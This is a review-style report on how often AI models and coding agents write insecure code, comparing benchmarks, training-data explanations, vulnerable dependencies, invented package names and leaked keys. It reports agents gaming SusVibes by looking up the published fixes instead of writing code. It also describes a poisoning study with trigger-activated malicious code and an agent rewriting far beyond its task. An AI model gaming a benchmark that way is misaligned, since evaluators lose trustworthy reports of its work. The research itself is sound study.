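Models can usually identify the flaws in the unsafe code they write. Sun and colleagues took flawed C and C++ code from three of their agents and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar unsafe code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but the experiment supports this one, since changing that other code changed the result.

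The agents rarely volunteered that their code might be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

The same gap appears in much older models. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) mentions an early study in which ChatGPT could describe vulnerabilities but still produced them. The best-known recent figures come from *Broken by Default*. Readers often compare these figures with each other, although they come from different sets of programs.

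| Result | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8% | Programs that the checker flagged | 500 prompts, seven models |
| 64.8% to 60.8% | Flagged programs before and after adding a security instruction | 50 prompts, five models |
| 78.7% | Proven flaws that a model found when reviewing its own code | 89 flawed programs from the 50-prompt set |

Nobody asked the models to review the larger set, so it would be a mistake to subtract 55.8 from 78.7 or to say that models recognise most of that set's flaws. The review test included only flawed programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The stricter scoring by Sun and colleagues is therefore better evidence of recognition.

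There are also reasons to treat the 55.8% with caution. The authors founded Cobalt AI and used their own checker, COBALT, to flag the code. They conclude that this type of checking should be mandatory for code that handles memory or security, so they have a commercial interest in a high figure. The models they tested were mostly small or old even in April 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they left out the strongest models of the time. They also ran every model at temperature zero.

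The rule for memory matters most. In C, a program that needs space for n whole numbers often asks for it with

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number usually takes four bytes. If the computer does this multiplication in 32 bits and n is 1,073,741,825, the product is too large to fit and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and may write more than a billion numbers into them. COBALT flags the line unless the program checks n first, and a mathematical solver confirms that some value of n causes the overflow.

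The proof is valid if arithmetic is 32-bit and n can take any value. On a 64-bit machine, the product would not wrap for any positive 32-bit n, and in many programs other code already limits n. Six standard tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws proven in the smaller set. The paper presents this as a failing of the tools, but the result also reflects how strict the rule is. The paper goes further than most static studies by reporting attempts to trigger seven selected flaws, six of which succeeded.

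The overflow rule affects the headline figure because the two categories with the highest rates, memory allocation (67%) and integer arithmetic (87%), depend on it. The other three categories, password storage, cryptography and input handling, do not depend on the rule and average about 42%, which is still a poor result.

The formula may explain why the security instruction had no effect on the memory tasks. If C programmers leave out the overflow check in careful projects as well as careless ones, an instruction that moves weight towards careful projects changes nothing. This is close to the paper's explanation, but the paper does not measure how common the check is.

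In *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation that includes new experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what models know about secure programming separately from how they behave. They turned 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions asked what a rule means, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, or whether it applies to a given case. Four models' average scores ranged from about 86% to 97%, depending on the model and the source of the rules. The models scored lowest on questions about why breaking the low-level C and C++ rules causes harm.

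The secure-and-working rate was 47.9 points below the knowledge score on programming tasks that called for short functions, and 72.9 points below it on tasks that called for complete web applications.

The direction of the gap is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. Recognising the right answer to a question and building a web application differ greatly in difficulty, and the second number includes applications that did not run. Qwen2.5-14B produced a working application in only 12.8% of attempts, so its result mostly reflects failure to build one rather than poor security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced one in 52.6% of attempts, and about two-thirds of its working applications resisted the attacks.

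Across ten models, those with higher knowledge scores still tended to write safer functions, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The trend for web applications was similar but weaker. But stronger models are usually better at most tasks, so these results don't show that teaching a model more rules would make its code safer.

Patir and colleagues tested something close to that by naming the relevant rule in the prompt. Among programs that worked, the secure share rose by 12.4 points. But fewer programs worked, and the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1.1 points. In some cases a model applied the rule incorrectly. One task put a visitor's text into an HTTP header, where a line break lets an attacker add more headers. The model's code checked only that the text was valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding, which allows line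 breaks.

A general security reminder worked better, at least for the stronger model. It raised the share of short functions that were both secure and working from 60.5% to 72.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, but only from 41.2% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. This may help explain why, in the experiments discussed earlier, such reminders helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in *Broken by Default*. The benefit seems to depend on the model and the type of flaw.

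The gap between how a model reviews code and how it writes code is unsurprising in a system trained by prediction. A request to review code resembles the start of a security discussion, where people name flaws, while a request to write a function resembles the start of ordinary code, where people often leave them in. A model can learn to predict both kinds of text well without connecting them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing tests does little to encourage protections the tests don't check.

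### What models copy and what they do not

Researchers can test directly for copying only if a model's training corpus is public, so that they can look up what it contains. For *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used several small models trained largely on The Stack v2. They started with 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each with its fix, and used a compact index of the corpus to estimate whether the models had seen the buggy version, the fixed version, or both.

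| In the training corpus | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither version | 67% |
| Only the fix | 14% |
| Both | 13% |
| Only the bug | 7% |

The researchers gave each model the code leading up to the line and had it continue five times. In every row, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix, although fixes should have come out ahead if models copied in simple proportion to their training data. They wrote the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and a corpus with only the fix helped very little.

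The models' internal probabilities give a slightly different result. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher average probability per token (a geometric mean) than the bug in 62% of pairs when the corpus contained only the fix, 57% when it contained neither version, and 44% when it contained only the bug, as one would expect if training data matters. But the lowest probability given to any token in the line was higher for the fix in 78% of pairs even when the corpus contained only the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take this to mean that the model has learned which version is right, but a score based on one token is a weak guide to what the model will write.

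Exposure also varied with how long a bug had survived. Bugs that appeared in the corpus without their fix had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before being corrected, compared with 6,373 for pairs where only the fix appeared. The bugs that appeared without their fix may be more natural mistakes, which both programmers and models make easily. That could also explain why models wrote bugs they had apparently never seen, since every pair in the collection began with a person writing the wrong line at that point. These are ordinary bugs and small models, so the findings may not hold for security flaws in code written by large models.

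*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* gives a different kind of evidence against simple copying by comparing model code with Stack Overflow answers. The study used a text search to look for each security pattern in 117 human answers and 411 programs from nine open-weight models. Model code was safer overall, but the differences for individual patterns went in opposite directions.

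| Unsafe pattern | Human answers | Model programs |
|---|---|---|
| User's text joined into an SQL query | 12% | 0% |
| Weak hash for passwords | 17% | 0% |
| Any website may call the service | 25% | 32% |
| Command run through the system shell | 14% | 42% |
| Client secret written into the program | 0% | 36% |

The first two are well-known old mistakes that the models no longer made. This matters for the endpoint at the start of the report because string-joined SQL, the standard example of a bad habit learned from tutorials, did not appear in these models' code. The models apparently inherited the third pattern. According to the study's text, people open their services to every website more often than models do, but its table shows the opposite. The last two are more common in model code than in the human answers, so copying those answers cannot explain them.

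The percentages are less certain than they look because each covers only the tasks where the pattern could occur, and the human samples are tiny. For shell commands, 14% is one answer out of seven and 42% is five programs out of twelve. For weak hashes, 17% is one answer out of six. Finding a pattern by text search also doesn't show that it is dangerous in that program. The large differences for secrets and SQL are probably real for these models, but the smaller ones could easily disappear in a bigger sample.

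Stack Overflow is also only part of a training corpus. Models may have learned to use placeholders from documentation or newer projects, which would still be copying, but from better sources. The study suggests a similar explanation, since many highly rated answers are old and the training data also includes more recent advice. On secrets, the study notes that the models write complete programs, averaging 50 lines against 14 for the human answers, and a complete program has to put something where the key goes. Complete tutorials do this too, often with a dummy value that the reader should replace. The habit of writing a value there could therefore come from teaching material, though not from the short answers in this sample.

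A second experiment in the same study helps explain which flaws persist. The researchers asked models to fix 21 short programs, each with a known flaw, and 77% of 131 attempts succeeded. Models replaced unsafe SQL in nearly every case, because the safe version is a direct substitute. They fixed path traversal in Python in only two of seven attempts, and failed in all three attempts to fix a program that redirected visitors to any address it received. Those repairs require adding a check, as do repairs to the file server that doesn't test for two dots and the C program that doesn't check for overflow. The code looks finished without the check, and nothing in the preceding lines makes a model likely to add it.

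A review by He et al. sorted the reported links between faults in training data and faults in model output into 12 families. It counted 101 links in 67 of the 114 papers reviewed. The largest family, with 22 papers, covers training data that has too few examples of a language, a library or a type of task. Fourteen papers link incorrect or outdated training code to incorrect output. About 60% of the links concern whether code works. These counts reflect what researchers have studied and don't measure how strong the effects are.

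Of the ten papers that link vulnerable training code to insecure output, most whose designs the review describes did not change the training. One measured Copilot's output by comparing how often it reproduced vulnerable and fixed code. In another, Jahanshahi and Mockus audited The Stack v2, a training corpus. A third added malicious examples of hardware-design code to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase, and the trained model produced the malicious code when the phrase appeared in a prompt. This shows that a model can learn an unsafe pattern from its data, but the researchers built those examples to be learned and gave them a trigger that ordinary bad code lacks.

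A cleaner test would train one model on the original corpus and another on a copy with the missing overflow checks added, then ask both for the same C functions. Trials that retrain models on cleaned data come closest to this test.

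## How often models and agents write insecure code

The most quoted figure for insecure model code comes from a 2021 study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in which about 40% of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot produced were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, 89 partly written programs to finish, 71 in C or Python and 18 in Verilog, a hardware design language. They built each one around a known type of weakness, and took those for C and Python from a public list of the most dangerous types. Because every task gave Copilot the chance to make one particular serious mistake, the figure doesn't measure how often it writes insecure code in ordinary programming. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, cites the result as early evidence that working code can still be exploitable.

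Other researchers later rewrote these tasks as plain-English requests. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 of these requests to seven tools from around 2024. One request was for a web function that reads an image's name from the URL and returns that file from an `images` folder. Gemini used the name without checking it, so a visitor could put `..` in it to reach files outside the folder, as with the Node.js file server. IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory`, a Flask function that refuses paths outside the folder.

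Pearce and colleagues relied on a static analyser and their own reading. Newer tests run the code and attack it.

### Attacks on working programs

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete, secure back ends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 application descriptions, including a forum and a shopping cart, with 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The researchers run functional tests to check whether each application works, then try to break into it. For example, if a model builds a calculator that uses `eval` to run the visitor's text as code, the calculator can pass its functional tests, but an attacker can send a command instead of a sum.

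A program counts towards the secure-and-working rate only if it passes every functional test and resists every attack, so a model can't score well by writing a program that does nothing. The attacks cover 13 types of weakness, and a program that resists them all may still have other weaknesses.

OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original test, wrote working programs for 62% of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks, in correctness as well as security, which would make sense if they had seen fewer examples of those frameworks.

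BaxBench starts from an empty project, whereas *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in existing projects. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, each based on a vulnerability that programmers introduced and later fixed.

One task uses the password-checking function in Django, a web framework. If the function returns immediately for an account without a usable password, an attacker can time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The safe version does the same amount of work either way. The researchers took the code from just before the fix and had an agent delete the function. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the security problem. The agent under test then had to write the function.

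The researchers judge the result by running the project's own tests plus the security tests that came with the fix. They kept a task only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also revised security tests that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. The average task requires 175 lines of code in a project of 236,000 lines.

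The best combination on functional tests was Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. Its solutions worked in 57.0% of tasks and were both secure and working in 11.8%. The insecure share of its working solutions was therefore

(57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 = 79%

Its password function for Django had exactly the timing flaw described above. (An earlier version of the benchmark gave 61% and 10.5% for the same combination, the figures in Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*.)

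The 79% figure is far too high as an estimate for features in general, because it applies to features that a human programmer had already got wrong once. It also doesn't quite measure default behaviour, since the agents' instructions included a mild reminder to consider security.

Stronger hints helped a little:

| Instructions to Claude 4 Sonnet | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working solutions |
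|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Choose the likely weaknesses first, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Avoid the weakness named in the prompt | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even when told which weakness to avoid, the agent left a vulnerability in almost three-quarters of its working solutions. When it had to identify the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task, although the average task has only one, and often still missed the right one. Some solutions that had been secure also stopped working. Naming the weakness therefore solved little for this model, and naming the relevant rule solved similarly little in the experiments by Patir and colleagues.

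### Current models

Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025. In October 2026, Kadam ran both benchmarks on thirteen models as part of a larger comparison of techniques for improving generated code. The table below shows seven of those models, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | BaxBench, secure and working | SusVibes, working | SusVibes, secure and working | Insecure share of working SusVibes solutions |
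|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5% | 94.6% | 56.5% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.4% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.2% | 91.3% | 47.7% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.1% | 84.4% | 42.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 44.7% | 80.1% | 37.4% | 53% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.4% | 66.6% | 27.3% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 83% |

More capable models produced secure, working code more often. Across the thirteen models, their rate of doing so on SusVibes had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Part of this correlation arises because code has to work before it can count as secure. Three much weaker models also raise the correlation, which is about 0.84 without them. The last column is better evidence because it covers only working solutions, and the insecure share there falls by half from the weakest model to the strongest. This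 comparison is still imperfect because stronger models also solve harder tasks.

Each of the ten stronger models wrote working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of all SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rate barely changes because stronger models finish more tasks, but a smaller share of their finished solutions is insecure. The overall rate therefore doesn't reflect this improvement, but a team that accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would get insecure code on about four in ten similar tasks.

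Other results for SusVibes tasks are much worse. The software-security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard, the *Agent Security League*, that uses a version with 200 tasks. In spring 2026, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.4% of them, but secure, working code for only 7.8%. The best combination at the time, Codex with GPT-5.4, produced secure, working code for 17.3%. By August the highest rate was 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5, according to Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The median across 24 combinations of tool and model was 14.8%.

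Kadam's best result is nearly twice the league's. The models and harnesses differ, but cheating may explain more of the gap. The repaired code for every SusVibes task is public, and Endor Labs found that agents with access to the project's history or the web routinely looked up the fix instead of writing their own code. The league tries to prevent and detect this. Kadam used the harness supplied with the benchmark, and if agents could find fixes there, Kadam's scores are too high. Newer models may also reproduce some fixes from their training data.

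The stricter rules made little difference to an older model, though this may be because a weaker agent is also worse at finding the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent had a secure-and-working rate of 6.5% in the original study and 4.5% in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in low scores, but a newer academic test that Kadam cites is closer to the league's results than to Kadam's own. The best of six frontier agents wrote secure, working code for 25.1% of that test's 450 tasks, which are based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Running the same current model under both sets of SusVibes rules would settle much of the disagreement.

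### SQL injection, cross-site scripting and Java

An overall rate can't show whether models repeat particular habits from public code. The longest series of results broken down by weakness and language comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning software. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages. In each task, the model receives one function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code. Each gap has a safe and an unsafe solution, and Veracode's own static analyser decides which the model wrote. The code must compile, but nobody tests whether it does what the comment asked.

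Two of the weaknesses are SQL injection and outdated cryptography. In cross-site scripting, a page displays a visitor's text without making it harmless, so the browser may run it as code. In log injection, a visitor adds a false entry to the program's log by submitting text that contains a line break. The second column of results is from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

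| | Secure code, 2025 report | Secure code, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated cryptography | 86% | 86% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% |
| Python | 62% | 62% |
| JavaScript | 57% | 57% |
| C# | 55% | 58% |
| Java | 29% | 29% |

The headline result in both years was 55% secure code. That doesn't quite fit the table, since the four weaknesses have equal numbers of tasks and average about 49% in 2026. Code that failed to compile may account for the difference. The 55% figure depends mostly on which weaknesses were tested. Testing only the first two would have produced a figure above 80%, and testing only cross-site scripting and log injection would have produced one below 15%.

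These averages also appear to include every model tested, even those from 2023, so they would rise slowly even if new models were much better. This may explain why the two publications disagree about Java. An October 2025 update in the first says that newer models were getting noticeably better at Java and slightly better at avoiding SQL injection, while the 2026 post says that Java performance is not improving.

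Veracode attributes the lack of progress mainly to training data. It argues that public code contains thousands of SQL queries built by joining strings and far fewer with placeholders, and that models learn whatever is most frequent. But models wrote the safe version of SQL queries 82% of the time, so SQL is the wrong example for this argument. If models copy the most common form, placeholders must be more common in the relevant data than Veracode assumes.

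Veracode suggests that newer training data may contain fewer SQL flaws, which could still explain the shift. Later stages of training could also explain it, because SQL injection is well known and easy to detect automatically, making it an obvious target for anyone filtering examples or designing rewards. Neither Veracode publication tests these explanations.

Cross-site scripting is also harder to fix than SQL injection. A placeholder in a SQL query is the right choice wherever the text comes from, but to prevent cross-site scripting, a program should escape text once, at the right point. Escaping it twice shows visitors stray symbols, and never escaping it leaves the program open to attack. Veracode's tasks give the model a single function, which often doesn't show where the text came from or whether the program has already escaped it. Better training data can't supply that information,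 but an agent could find it by reading the rest of the project, so these low scores may not apply to agents.

The Java result is harder to explain this way, since the tasks in all four languages test the same weaknesses and many models did badly in Java even on SQL injection. Veracode suggests that much public Java is server code written before programmers widely understood SQL injection. This is the best support for the training-data explanation in the series, but it remains a guess. The five Java tasks for each weakness might be harder, and Veracode did not count safe and unsafe Java queries in any training corpus. Anyone could count such queries in a public corpus such as The Stack v2 and check whether the balance in each language matches what models write.

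Differences between models suggest that training after pretraining affects how often they write secure code. In October 2025, GPT-5 wrote secure code for 70% of tasks and GPT-5 Mini for 72%, compared with 52% for GPT-5-chat, which answers without a reasoning stage, and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These gaps are hard to attribute to public code, which all the companies can use. Veracode proposes that reasoning works like an internal code review, or that OpenAI trained its reasoning models on security. Reasoning alone is not enough to reach the GPT-5 scores, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering and wrote secure code for only 59% of tasks.

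Zhao and colleagues also found that models had different strengths. Kimi K2 did better on cryptography and Gemini 3 Pro on access control, the rules about who may do what. A shared pool of public code doesn't readily explain these differences either, though each model's developer may select different training data from it.

### Developers, models and agents on the same issues

None of these tests shows whether models write less secure code than people do. SusVibes can't be used for that comparison because its designers chose features that the original programmers had implemented insecurely, so those programmers would score zero.

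*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using 21,294 GitHub issues (bug reports or change requests) that developers had already patched. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote its own patch for each issue, given the issue and the files the developers had changed. Three static analysers then scanned for new vulnerabilities, and the researchers counted one only if at least two analysers flagged the same file.

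Llama introduced 185 vulnerabilities, about one per 115 issues, and the developers introduced 20, about one per 1,065. Both rates are low, but most issues have little to do with security, and the voting rule misses any flaw that only one analyser detects.

The types of mistake also differed. Llama's patches had 54 cases in which `eval` could run untrusted text and 12 of weak cryptography, while the developers' patches had neither. One issue was a request for stronger password hashing, which scrambles passwords before storage. The project already used Argon2, which is designed to slow down guessing, but Llama wrote its own scheme using two fast general-purpose methods, SHA-256 and the long-outdated MD5. A beginner's tutorial might use short solutions like these, but a model could also choose them simply because they are short.

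The ninefold gap comes from a comparison that favours the developers. Their patches had been accepted into the projects, usually after review. Llama had one attempt and no reviewer, and it rewrote whole files instead of changing a few lines.

Sajadi and colleagues also examined patches from three agents for 2,294 of the issues. They excluded test files and scripts that only reproduced a bug, and found 148 vulnerabilities in OpenHands's patches, three in AutoCodeRover's and two in HoneyComb's. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gap between them. OpenHands had more autonomy and could run commands, create files and edit anything in the project.

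With that freedom, the agent introduced 148 vulnerabilities, concentrated in a few issues. All of them came from 15 issues, and 124 came from just three. In the worst case, the agent answered a Django issue with a patch of more than 500,000 lines. The researchers think it got caught in loops, rewriting parts of the project it did not need to touch. The other agent introduced vulnerabilities in three issues, compared with 15 for this one.

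Another of the 15 shows how a wider rewrite can introduce a flaw. A Django check failed because a sort instruction ended up in the wrong part of a query. The developers removed that instruction by changing a few lines. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer, which normally builds queries safely, and wrote the SQL by hand. It used placeholders, which are meant to prevent SQL injection, for the values, but it inserted the column names directly, which made injection possible.

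Experiments with programmers have given mixed results. In a study by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam summarises, 36% of participants with an AI assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without one. A study by Sandoval and colleagues, cited by Morkonda and colleagues, found no significant difference on low-level C tasks. The Perry study used an early Codex model, and both experiments measured people using an assistant, not a model working alone. No study appears to have compared current agents with experienced developers on the same ordinary tasks under the same review.

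### Why the rates differ so much

The percentages in this section range from under 1% to over 80%, mainly because the tests count different things.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as insecure | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | A partly written program that invites a known weakness | An analyser or a researcher finds the weakness | About 40% of programs |
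| Vero and colleagues | A description of a complete back end | An attack succeeds | About half of working programs |
| Zhao and colleagues | A request for a feature that a programmer once got wrong | A security test fails | 79% of working solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Veracode | One function with a gap | Veracode's analyser flags the code | 45% of completions, working or not |
| Sajadi and colleagues | A GitHub issue and the relevant files | Two of three analysers flag the same file | Under 1% of issues for Llama 3.3 |

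The tasks, languages and weaknesses differ between the first and fourth rows, so those rows don't show that models got slightly worse between 2021 and 2025. *Broken by Default* reports that 55.8% of code was insecure, whereas Veracode's 55% is the share of secure code. The 55.8% figure also depends on a strict rule about overflow.

The measured rate of insecure code can depend as much on the analyser as on the model. In one study that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17% of the same set.

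Which model appears safer can depend on the test. Veracode found that 65% of gpt-oss-120b's completions were secure, compared with 53% of Claude Sonnet 4's. On SusVibes, 4.9% of gpt-oss-120b's solutions were both secure and working in Kadam's run, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 11.8% in the original study. Completing a single function securely is weak evidence that a model can add a secure feature to a large project, which is what a company choosing a coding agent needs to know.

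## Old dependencies, exposed secrets and permissive settings

A program with sound logic can still be unsafe because of the packages it installs, the keys it contains or the settings it runs with. Example projects need these too, and their authors usually choose whatever gets a reader started fastest.

### Old versions and retired functions

Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote. A Python project usually lists them in `requirements.txt`, where a line such as `requests==2.31.0` pins the package to an exact version. Tutorial authors pin versions so that their examples will still run next year. The same line on a live system keeps out later security fixes, and attackers can look up an old version's flaws in public databases.

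A corpus gathered over years favours old versions even if every programmer stays up to date. Suppose a library releases a version each January, everyone switches at once, and people write the same amount of code every year. In a corpus covering five full years and the first three months of the sixth, the newest version's share of the examples is only

0.25 / 5.25 = 4.8%

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of calls to deprecated functions, which are functions that a library's maintainers have marked for retirement. Addresses also become outdated. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes organisations that rename their accounts. A stranger can then register the old name while models still recommend it.

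Retired functions are usually the lesser danger because code that calls them tends to fail as soon as it runs. For example, the registration endpoint that He and colleagues show calls `DataFrame.append()`, which no longer works in current versions of the data library pandas. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. The paper also reports that leading models solved only 48% to 51% of the tasks in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which require code for a particular library version. Both results predate the current models.

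A package version with a known security flaw often installs and runs without errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside each package they imported. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers used at least one version with a publicly known flaw. The models also often chose the same versions. `requests` has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the version numbers given for it were 2.31.0. The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff, and most of the flaws were public before that cutoff.

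These percentages overstate how much the models contribute to the problem. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and where a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026. That is probably why Django 6.0.1 tops their list of vulnerable versions, even though it came out after the training cutoffs of nearly all the models.

When GPT-5.4 had to write versions beside its imports, it did so for 95% of packages, and 46% of its answers were exposed to a known flaw. When it wrote a `requirements.txt` file, it left out about 94% of the versions, so a developer would get the newest releases. Even then, 28% of answers were exposed, because some of the newest releases have known flaws. Old version numbers therefore explain perhaps 18 of the 46 percentage points.

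Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies:

| Answers with a known flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers requested | 46.2% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Also told to avoid versions with known flaws | 44.0% | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| Given a list of the safest versions | 10.9% | 15.0% | 15.8% |

The instruction failed because a model can't avoid flawed versions without information about which ones are flawed. Supplying that information worked. None of these models could look anything up, but an agent can query the package registry or install the latest release.

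Agents still build applications with flawed dependencies. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build 400 web applications from 100 specifications, half of them with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported 1,471 known flaws in the dependencies of the 340 applications written for Python or Node.js, an average of more than four per application. Andročec did not check whether an attacker could exploit them.

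The security paragraph reduced total findings by about a third but roughly doubled the number of packages. It included instructions to use password hashing and secure sessions, and the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. With more packages, the applications had more high-severity flaws in their dependencies, though no more per package. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half.

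### Package names that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one normally fails, but in an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the name and waits for others to follow the recommendation.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked every package name against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names didn't exist when the model produced them. A 2024 test with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the main improvement is that DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, now matches the commercial models. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that smaller models running on a user's own computer invented packages for 0%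 to 10% of routine requests and 40% to 73% of requests designed to induce this mistake.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of every model. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

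These errors are hard to explain by the claim that models repeat what is common, because working code can't conventionally use a package that doesn't exist. Churilov suggests that tutorials contribute by calling packages by informal names. For example, Python programs import the image library OpenCV as `cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Models may also extend naming patterns to packages that don't follow them. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package, which fits either explanation.

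### Keys in example code

Programs use secret keys to identify themselves to services such as databases and payment processors. Tutorials put dummy keys in the code, such as `api_key="YOUR-KEY"`. If someone substitutes a real key and uploads the file, anyone who can read the repository can use the key, and so can a coding agent that comes across it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models are particularly likely to hard-code credentials when users ask for a complete working example.

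People often commit passwords and keys to GitHub without help from a model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a search that found 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked keys, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. It also retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026.

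According to the same report, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, matching the human rate. The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent, since 3.2% is 32 per 1,000 and a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month.

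For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits, so a doubled rate per commit may mean a similar rate per line. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the users changed too, as monthly commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. Users also decide what to commit and may have pasted in the keys themselves. The gap closed within months, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from the model.

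Hard-coded keys also appear outside demonstrations. GitGuardian found at least one key in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, and thinks teams take less care when they believe nobody outside can look. Internal repositories may have a higher rate because they are larger, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that production code is free of hard-coded keys.

A model that exposes secrets may be repeating official instructions. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, tell users to put keys directly into a configuration file. It counted 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked when it found them.

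Hosting services sometimes leak keys even when the code handles them correctly, and better training data would not prevent those leaks. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on sites that host AI models, identified 936 that had followed the official guidance on secrets but may have exposed them through public logs. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many actual leaks.

### Settings that suit a demonstration

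Permissive settings remove obstacles for someone trying out a program, and most of those obstacles exist to stop attackers.

| Setting | Why it helps in a demonstration | What it allows in production |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Errors appear in the browser | Strangers see the program's internals and may run code |
| Access from any web origin | A page and a server at different addresses can communicate | Pages on other websites can read the server's responses |
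| Container runs as root, the all-powerful account | Nothing fails for lack of permission | An attacker who takes over the program controls the whole container |
| Storage or network ports open to all | The developer can connect from anywhere | Anyone can read the files or try to log in |
| No per-user access rules in the database | The only user sees all the data, as intended | Users can read one another's records |

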